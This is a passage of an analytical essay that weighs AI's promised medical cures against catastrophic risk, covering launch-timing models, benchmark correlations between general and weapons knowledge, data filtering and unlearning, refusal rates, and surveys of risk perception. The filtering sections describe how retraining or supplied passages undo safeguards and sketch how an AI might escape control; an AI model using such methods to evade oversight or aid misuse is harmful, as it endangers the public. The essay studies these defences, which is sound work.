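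Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn the most about safety once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret military programs or less careful countries, and he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

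A patient who agrees to an operation with a 19% chance of death doesn't think the operation is safe. Someone who says that AI is safe enough may mean that the risk is low or that it is worth taking, and Jones and Bostrom support only the second claim. An optimist who cites them for the first has mistaken the value of the cures for evidence that the risk is low.

Bostrom also concedes that if medicine could slow aging without superintelligence, delaying superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% in five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a 9.5-year delay would now (5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5). So the better the prospects for curing aging with narrow tools like AlphaFold, the weaker the case for hurrying toward superintelligence.

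### Whether the patients would survive

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill the patients it was meant to save, but they do not think the only choices are to build it now or never. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds, and they want people to take the time to do it properly.

They disagree with Bostrom mainly about how high the risk is. If the risk starts at 99%, the best wait before launch under Bostrom's own formula is about 16 years when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 35 years when research cuts it by 1% a year. If research makes no progress, it is best never to launch.

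Yudkowsky and Soares recommend narrow AI and ordinary research on treatments such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines. They also recommend brain preservation for people who would die before the cures arrive, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. They argue that any AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain.

If that is right, dying before the launch isn't necessarily final, and waiting does less harm than Bostrom assumes. In the example with a 20% risk, the best wait would grow from 8 months to about 7 years if doctors preserved everyone who died and each person had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch. But the 50% is only a guess. Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and very few people have arranged to have theirs preserved.

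The alternatives to superintelligence are also much better for some patients than for others. A 50-year-old with a slow disease may live to benefit from ordinary research. A 90-year-old probably won't, and would do better with superintelligence unless it is very likely to kill everyone or brain preservation works. Bostrom therefore expects the best launch date for the old and sick to be earlier than for the young and healthy.

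Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in such danger. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a surgeon operates on someone who has agreed to it, while superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the families, who haven't been asked either. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that some people privately want to take the gamble for their own immortality, and they call this villainy.

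Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper just as strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it and a recent paper by Amodei as making a case for faster AI, and he calls that case "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Wanting the cures and still slowing down

*The costs of caution* (Kelsey Piper, 2023) shows that someone can feel the appeal of the cures personally and still want to wait. Piper was answering a man who had asked what a moratorium on AI would mean for people with terminal illnesses, an objection she thought deserved full consideration. Medicine has tens of thousands of top researchers, and she estimated that AI could supply hundreds of millions of better ones. On that estimate, someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of getting it within years of such AI arriving.

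Piper's grandparents were in their nineties. Since she was 15, she had hoped that the science of aging would advance fast enough for them to see their great-great-grandchildren marry, and she thought that hurrying advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow AI development because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. Her estimate of that risk assumed little progress on safety, and she was optimistic that people could build such AI safely if they had a lot more time.

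Piper also accepted the premise, shared by critics of the optimists, that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans can do and much more. She wrote that the hopes and the fears both rest on this belief. She thought it was a mistake to argue for caution by dismissing AI as a trivial toy, as she had seen some people do, because if AI were only a toy there would be little to fear.

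One reader replied that they had thought about the question while their wife was dying, and that they still favored caution. Another asked why companies that owned such AI would care for the poor, who already die of curable diseases. This is also a problem for Bostrom's calculation, because if only some people got the treatments, everyone else would share the risk of the launch without gaining the 1,400 years.

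### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Amodei, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares differ over how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. They also need to know how quickly safety research reduces the risk, how long the cures would let people live, and whether narrow tools could produce the cures without superintelligence. Evidence could in principle settle all these questions, though perhaps not before people have to decide.

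But people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what to do. Take the example in which the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Suppose that someone cares about the survival of humanity, including everyone who might be born later, and not about how long people now alive will live. Deaths from old age don't threaten humanity's survival, so waiting is costly only because some other disaster might wipe everyone out first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would remove it, the same formula gives:

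t = (1/0.105) × ln(0.2 × 0.106 / 0.001) ≈ 29 years.

Bostrom's figure of 8 months and this figure of 29 years are based on the same beliefs about how dangerous the AI is. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly concluded that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper and says that a full answer would have to consider them.

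The worth of a very long life is also partly a question of values, as is whether anyone may risk the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. Researchers could measure how much risk people say they would take for an extra century of life, but that wouldn't show whether a willing majority would be justified in imposing the risk on everyone else.

Amodei's claim that nobody can stop AI is harder to classify. It is a claim about facts, because it predicts what governments will choose, but their choice will depend partly on whether enough of their citizens would rather have the cures soon, as Bostrom's argument favors, or wait, as Piper would.

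## Whether helpful and harmful capabilities rise together in tests

People would have less need to choose between early cures and caution if companies could build AI that was very good at medicine but bad at causing harm. Nielsen doubts that they can, because he thinks much of the same knowledge serves both purposes. Researchers can test part of this by giving many AI models the same exams, and the models that do best in ordinary subjects usually also know the most about weapons. But researchers have also tried removing dangerous knowledge from models while leaving the rest, which has worked better than the exam results alone would suggest.

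### How closely the scores move together

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied 26 chat models, all now long out of date. They suspected that many popular AI safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They measured capability with 12 tests, including school mathematics, commonsense reasoning and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

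They put the 12 sets of scores on a common scale and found the weighted total that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. If the tests were unrelated and there were a great many models, it would capture only about a twelfth, or 8%. So a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, including the medical one.

Statisticians call a shared pattern like this a *general factor*. It summarizes the scores but doesn't prove that one underlying ability produces them. The scores may rise together because companies that spend more on training improve everything at once.

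Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this total and by their score on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n).

The rank correlation is 100% for identical rankings, −100% for opposite rankings, and near zero for unrelated ones. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in knowledge of weapons. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%.

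Ren and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They counted wrong answers as safer. Safety correlated with general ability at −87.5% in biology, −81.1% in chemistry and −86.0% in computer security, so weapons-related knowledge rose with general ability about as closely as scores on one college entrance exam track scores on the other.

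The more capable models were much better at recognizing what people consider wrong, with a correlation of 82%. But they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Their knowledge of right and wrong improved along with their other capabilities, but their disposition to behave well didn't reliably improve.

### What the weapons questions measure

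WMDP leaves out the most sensitive information and asks about related subjects instead. One question asks which kind of modified virus is good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which anyone designing a gene therapy needs to know. Some of the correlation between WMDP scores and medical knowledge therefore comes from the choice of questions. This is roughly what Nielsen would predict, but it also means that a high score doesn't necessarily indicate danger.

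A model can also score above chance without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer in the biology section gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three models only the answers, without the questions, all three still answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly (32%). Stronger models are probably better at spotting such clues, so part of the correlation may reflect skill at taking tests.

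Even a model that really knows the answers may be far from able to help someone make a weapon. Two human experts working without outside help averaged 60.5% on WMDP's biology section. All 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) beat them, including a small one from Meta that scored about 72%. Yet earlier studies, which the lab cites, found that models scoring 60% to 75% gave people no significant advantage over using the internet. The trial in which novices did laboratory work with and without AI supports the same conclusion. WMDP is best understood as a measure of what a model can recall. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer these questions is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, at least until someone gives it the missing facts.

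### Knowledge and refusal

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in July 2025, some both with and without extended reasoning, which produced 21 sets of scores. The rank correlation between the published scores for general knowledge and for WMDP biology is about 72%. The two kinds of score clearly still rose together, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 one because it uses a single test of general knowledge.

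The lab also tested whether models could find mistakes deliberately planted in the instructions for biology experiments. Human experts found 38.4% of them, and OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%. The models that were strongest in general and in biology tended to do best. The lab counted their success as a danger because a model that can explain why an experiment failed would remove one of an attacker's main obstacles. A cancer researcher would want the same help, so the helpful and harmful capabilities rise together in this test because they are the same capability.

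The lab also measured how often each model refused openly dangerous biology questions and requests whose danger was subtler, and concluded that hazardous knowledge and refusal "may be independent". The published scores roughly support this. The correlation between WMDP biology scores and refusal is about 23% for the openly dangerous questions and 48% for the subtler requests, so the more knowledgeable models refused somewhat more often, if anything. Neither figure is precise, because there are only 21 sets of scores, from seven companies.

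How often a model refused seems to have depended more on which company made it than on how much knowledge it had. Anthropic's Claude models refused between 68% and 96% of the subtler requests, while Alibaba's Qwen models refused between 13% and 33%, though the better Qwen models had almost as much knowledge as Claude. The clearest case of refusals changing while knowledge stayed the same is Qwen-3-32b. It scored about 83% on WMDP biology with or without extended reasoning, but using extended reasoning cut its refusals of openly dangerous questions from 79% to 36%.

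A model can evidently have detailed knowledge of dangerous biology and still refuse to share it, which supports optimists who rely on AI's dispositions. But the evidence counts against expecting good dispositions to come automatically with greater ability. If refusal depends on each company's choices, the optimist needs a reason to think that nearly every company will choose well and that users won't find a way around the refusals.

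More recent evidence from outside biology also gives little support to the idea that models automatically become safer as they become more capable. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for personal advice from fictional people with few options, such as refugees without papers. The four weakest models gave the least safe advice, but safety showed no clear trend among the eight strongest. Claude Opus 4.8's advice was easier for people to follow than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, scoring 3.63 out of 5 compared with 2.92, but it was slightly less safe. Bad personal advice is very different from help with a weapon, and the study is useful here only because it separates understanding a person's problem from keeping that person safe.

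### Taking the knowledge out

If models learn about weapons because companies train them on nearly everything, companies could use *data filtering*, which removes text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. They could also use *unlearning*, which adjusts a model after training to suppress what it has learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested both kinds of capability in several language models they trained from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To filter the training data, they had another AI model compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or about 8% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, a less strict version used a second program to review the flagged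 documents and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

They removed the WMDP questions that models could answer without seeing the question. They also tried a version in which the model judged each answer separately and couldn't compare the choices. Guessing would score 25% on either:

| Training data | WMDP biology, choices shown together | WMDP biology, choices judged separately | Average of four ordinary tests |
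|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer choices appeared together, the gentler filter halved the model's score on dangerous knowledge, from 18 points above guessing to 9. When the model judged each choice separately, the score fell by about 84%, from 11.3 points above guessing to 1.8. General ability hardly changed, even though it rises together with dangerous knowledge across commercial models.

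Unlearning did about as well at first. O'Brien and colleagues used a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. But the method quickly stopped working when they trained the models a little further on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The dangerous knowledge was apparently still in the models. The filtered models didn't recover any such knowledge from this training, because they had little to recover.

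The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the missing material, through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get. WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, though they cover only relatively harmless knowledge.

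A more serious weakness of filtering is that when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An AI agent with internet access could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the AI might not add much. That is reasonable for a small model that repeats what it reads, but Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to make discoveries. An AI that could use scattered papers and new experiments to work out how aging damages cells could probably also work out much of what a filter had removed.

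Filtering also changes a model's behavior much less than its knowledge. When other researchers removed insulting and abusive text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a bad request. Details of virology, by contrast, come from a small share of documents, so a company can remove most of them.

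### Removing the ability to hack

A company could also try to filter out material on cyberattacks, but a partial success might achieve less than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose that a company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and that its new model would score 90% if trained on everything and 80% if trained without the cyberattack material. Then:

- rise without the removal: 90 − 30 = 60 points
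- rise with the removal: 80 − 30 = 50 points
- share of the rise that the removal undoes: 10 / 60 ≈ 17%

Five sixths of the increase in hacking ability would remain. The removal looks more effective when measured by the failure rate on the test, which doubles from 10% to 20%. But an attacker can usually try again, and a model that fails only one time in five will soon succeed. If the company lets people download the model, they can also train it on the missing material themselves.

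Hacking ability is probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of virology because it depends less on rare facts. A programmer who understands why a piece of code is unsafe can repair it or exploit it. A company could delete examples of attacks from the training data, but removing the understanding of software that makes attacks possible would also ruin the model's ability to program.

### What medicine would lose

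An optimist might hope that companies will improve on the filtering O'Brien and colleagues did, producing an AI that knows enough biology to cure aging and cancer but too little to help Nielsen's cultist. Whether this is possible depends on how much of the filtered-out knowledge doctors also need.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a lot of medical text. The documents it discarded include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, and a report on a possible way to prevent the rejection of transplanted lungs. The list of suspicious terms includes "T-cell engager", a type of cancer drug, and the name of a cancer caused by a virus. Even the less strict filter removed an explanation of how to find cancer proteins that predict how a patient's disease will progress.

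Some of these losses are mistakes that a better filter would avoid. The filter also discarded an article about a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID and a discussion of how to protect software from copying. In a test on labeled documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of all the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they regard improving precision as an ordinary engineering problem.

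Better engineering can save the basketball tournament and probably the Crohn's disease review. It can't do much for gene therapy, because knowing how to get a virus past the immune system is both useful and dangerous. The Arc Institute faced the same problem when it left human viruses out of Evo 2. Amodei's forecast begins with preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, the goal that a strict biology filter would set back most. The filter might hinder aging research far less, since much of what researchers need to know about aging has no obvious connection with epidemics.

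The ordinary tests that O'Brien and colleagues used can't measure this loss. They included school and college biology but nothing like designing a drug. The researchers found no harm to unrelated abilities, but medical research is closely related to the biology that was filtered out. To measure the loss, someone would have to train two strong models, one with the dangerous biology and one without, and compare how well they help with real medical research.

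The 2026 report on safety research priorities, which grew out of a meeting in Singapore, concluded that unlearning can make models safer but also prevents some good uses of the knowledge it suppresses. It said that safe design will always mean giving up some useful capability, and that nobody yet understands which capabilities data filtering can remove effectively.

One way to limit the loss to legitimate research is to keep the dangerous knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use a passage it has just read could be an advantage if the company controls access to the model. The company could offer the model to everyone but give only approved researchers a restricted library to use with it. A hepatitis laboratory would lose little, and a stranger who got past the model's refusals would find little dangerous knowledge in it. Anthropic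 already selects users in a similar way when it offers Mythos to approved biomedical organizations. The arrangement would work less well for an AI that can discover the library's contents for itself.

### Correlation and necessity

Larger commercial AI models may know more about both medicine and weapons because companies train them on much the same text, and larger models learn more of it. Similarly, cities with more libraries tend to have more bars because both increase with population. A mayor could still close the bars without closing the libraries, and it may likewise be possible to remove a model's knowledge of weapons while keeping its knowledge of medicine. Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a 91% correlation with WMDP biology scores, higher than the correlation between general ability and those scores.

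Ren and colleagues and Shanghai AI Lab also left out the AI systems least likely to fit the pattern, because they compared only general language models. AlphaFold can't answer a WMDP question or write a computer virus, yet it predicts protein shapes far better than any human. A study that included many narrow tools like AlphaFold would find a much weaker connection between usefulness to medicine and general knowledge of weapons.

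The correlations don't prove Nielsen's claim, and *Deep Ignorance* is direct evidence against its strongest version. But his claim holds up better for the skills that matter most to him, such as finding the mistake in an experiment or choosing a virus to carry a gene. Changing the training data can't remove these skills for attackers while keeping them for doctors, so people would have to control who uses the model.

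Filtering is also mainly a defense against misuse. An AI that escaped its makers' control would do so by planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. A filter would probably leave any model that is good at programming with much of its ability to break into computers. Finding the cures would probably require a great deal of planning, so a company can't remove the ability to plan and still have Amodei's virtual biologist. To prevent an escape, the optimist has to rely on the AI's disposition, human oversight or narrow tools.

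Even against misuse, a filter protects people only from the model that has it. Suppose that ten companies build AI strong enough to help design an epidemic, and that each has a 90% chance of removing the dangerous knowledge effectively, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

An attacker needs only one powerful model whose training data wasn't filtered. An optimist who relies on filtering therefore has to predict that governments will require it or companies will agree on it, and that nobody will release a powerful model without it. Companies can easily share filters, and none loses customers by leaving out instructions for a weapon. But a company that sells AI to vaccine makers would have a good reason to keep virology in the training data.

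## What surveys and psychology show about people who hold both beliefs

Some optimists expect AI to be safe because they trust its dispositions, human oversight or narrow tools. Others may expect great things from AI and feel that it is safe because they like the idea of it, without asking how the two expectations fit together. Psychologists first studied this habit with older technologies such as nuclear power, and surveys now find a similar pattern for AI.

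### Risk and benefit as opposites

People who rate a technology as more beneficial usually rate it as less risky. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this depended on whether a person liked the technology. People who liked it tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Actual risk and benefit should tend to rise together, though, because useful things can be dangerous, but people ban or abandon anything that does a lot of harm and no good.

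Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it, a shortcut they called the *affect heuristic*. But people in the 1994 study might instead have weighed the good against the bad, decided whether the technology was worthwhile on balance, and based their answers about both risk and benefit on that conclusion. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling played a part.

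In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of them could take as long as they liked, while the others had about five seconds for each rating. The pattern was stronger under time pressure, which suggests that it didn't come from careful thought. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk and benefit ratings were perfect opposites, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation across students for each item averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and slightly positive without it.

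The evidence from this experiment is fairly weak because the groups were small and the result depends on how it is calculated. When Finucane and colleagues calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out two extreme ones, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The second experiment was a better test. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts made only one kind of claim: that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. One text praised the safety record of nuclear power without mentioning how useful the electricity was. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from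 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

The results behind these averages varied a lot. Only half of the readings moved the targeted judgment in the intended direction. In those cases, the other judgment moved the opposite way 45% of the time, about twice as often as it moved the same way (23%). It did not change 31% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The average changes, again on a 10-point scale, were:

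| Text claimed that | Change in the other judgment |
|---|---|
| risk is high | benefit fell by 1.01 |
| risk is low | benefit rose by 0.74 |
| benefit is high | risk fell by 0.62 |
| benefit is low | risk fell by 0.14 |

The most relevant result here is that reading only about a technology's advantages made people think it was safer. Someone who reads a lot about AI curing cancer could similarly come to feel that AI is safe, without reading any arguments about safety. Reading about a technology's risks also made people think it was less beneficial. This effect was larger, but that may only be because the texts about risk were more persuasive.

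The exception was the text claiming low benefit, which did not make the technologies seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may sense that useless technologies are rarely dangerous. If the same holds for AI, persuading people that the cures are unlikely would not make them more afraid of it.

Neither team showed that feeling connects people's judgments of risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean roughly "bad" and "beneficial" to mean roughly "good". Some of the changes in judgment may also have been sensible, since a reader who learns that nuclear plants rarely have accidents could reasonably conclude that they supply electricity more reliably. The connection is even closer for AI, because an AI that does what people ask is both safer and more useful than one that doesn't.

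### The same pattern with AI

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements describing what AI might do or become within ten years. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements. "AI improves our health" received the most favorable overall rating, and "AI is misused by criminals" the least favorable. People also considered criminal misuse the riskiest.

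Statements that people thought riskier also tended to seem less useful to them, with a correlation of −0.52. This doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, since criminal misuse of AI really is dangerous and is no use to most people. The more revealing result is that people who saw more risk on average also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Some of this may come from which statements each person happened to get, because someone given several about crime and war would probably have rated risk high and benefit low.

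Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts. The correlation between risk and benefit was only about −0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that goes with variation in the other:

- public: 0.64² ≈ 41%
- experts: 0.30² = 9%

The experts apparently treated risk and benefit more as separate questions. They may not represent the whole field, since most worked in Germany and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and by writing to people who had recently published papers.

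Respondents also rated how likely each development was, which bears more directly on the charge of inconsistency. A person who expects AI to do a great deal has some reason to expect both more benefit and more risk. Members of the public who thought the developments more likely saw slightly more of both, with correlations of 0.14 for benefit and 0.21 for risk. Among the experts, the correlation was 0.40 for benefit but only 0.14 for risk, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a group that small. These experts come closest to the optimists whom critics have in mind, because those who expected more from AI also expected more benefit but hardly any more risk. They could still be consistent if they trusted AI's dispositions or the people in charge of it, but they weren't asked to explain their ratings.

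*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, uses separate sets of questions for AI's benefits and risks because people may think both are high. Someone can coherently answer yes both to a benefit question, whether AI will help humanity deal with threats to its existence, and to a risk question, whether unchecked AI could itself become such a threat.

An experiment modeled on the one in Oregon could test the charge more directly. Researchers would tell people only that AI will soon be far more capable than they had thought, then ask them about its benefits and risks. People who reason from capability should raise their estimate of the benefits. They should also raise their estimate of the risks, unless they have grounds to trust the AI or its makers. People who go by an overall feeling about AI would tend to raise one estimate and lower the other.

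### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of experts gives less support to the idea that hope about AI reduces fear of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. For one question, the researchers had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

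Good outcomes seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of the researchers. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. As shares of everyone who answered:

- optimists who put extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more: 0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 33%
- optimists who put them below 5%: 0.68 × 0.52 ≈ 35%

Nearly half of the optimists took the possibility of disaster seriously, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

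The question assumed that very capable AI would exist, so nobody could give a low answer because they doubted it would. That doubt would have contradicted expecting AI to cure aging. The answers are therefore rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe given such AI. Under the earlier test, the optimist's estimate can be at most about 6%. The median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, just below that limit, but the average was 9%, and 38% of the researchers said 10% or more. The match is loose, because curing aging might not require AI that beats people at everything, and some catastrophes fall short of extinction.

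The question's design also limits what we can learn from it. Its example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which a researcher could have considered likely while doubting that AI will cure aging. Because the five answers had to add up to 100%, anyone who was very confident of a good outcome had to give a bad one a low probability. Even so, 64% of the researchers gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

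Small changes in wording made a large difference to other answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task, and asked others how likely such machines were by certain years. Answers to the first version implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. These gaps suggest that many of the forecasts were rough guesses, and a person who guesses separately about medicine and about catastrophe could easily give inconsistent numbers. They don't show that any of the researchers held contradictory beliefs, because different researchers answered the different versions.

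The survey is also three years old. The researchers who answered it in 2023 expected solving a Millennium Prize problem to be among the milestones that would take longest, but in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Some of the researchers have probably changed their minds about both the benefits and the danger.

### Asking the same people about cures and catastrophe

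A newer project from the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to asking about both beliefs. It regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI.

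The next round was about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress included a 10-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate. That increase would be an enormous achievement, but it is less than a seventh of the 75 years added by the doubling of lifespan that Amodei describes. A forecaster who expects these gains doesn't necessarily expect AI to cure aging and disease.

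Putting both questions to one panel is the right approach, but the panel's averages can't show whether the same people are hopeful and unafraid. For example, five of ten forecasters might expect the cures and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while the other five don't expect them and put it at 10%. The average would be 6%. It would also be 6% if the two groups' estimates were swapped, but then the forecasters who expect the cures would be the more worried ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare each person's answers on medicine and catastrophe. They would also have to ask for reasons, because two people can give the same numbers when only one of them is being consistent.

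### The limits of explaining a belief by its motive

If such a study confirmed the critics' suspicion that many optimists feel safe because they badly want the cures, those optimists would not necessarily be inconsistent, because someone who goes by feeling may have no view about how powerful AI will be. Their two beliefs could both be true, but they would have no good grounds for expecting AI to be safe.

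The finding also would not show that the danger is high, only that a hopeful person would have estimated a higher risk without hope. If hope has lowered someone's estimate from 10% to 5%, the true risk could still be 2% or 40%.

It does affect how much weight the person's opinion deserves. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a certain AI is safe, and you ask an impartial judge who calls safe systems safe 90% of the time and dangerous ones safe 20% of the time. If the judge says that this one is safe, the chance that it is rises to:

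0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

A hopeful judge who also calls dangerous systems safe 80% of the time would raise it only to:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

If someone judges AI to be safe because they hope it will cure diseases, their judgment is almost no evidence that AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous either. Similarly, if a critic doubts the cures partly because they fear AI, that fear is a reason to give their opinion of medicine less weight, but it doesn't change how long clinical trials take.

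People on each side can easily find such explanations for the other side's views. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers who answered the question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median specialist in existential risk put it at 4.75%. Many of the specialists probably chose their field because they were already worried, but that doesn't show that 4.75% is too high.

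Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on its author's motives. Even if Pope and Belrose badly wanted AI to be safe, Byrnes would still have had to answer their claim that training an AI tends to remove any secret plan it has to kill people.
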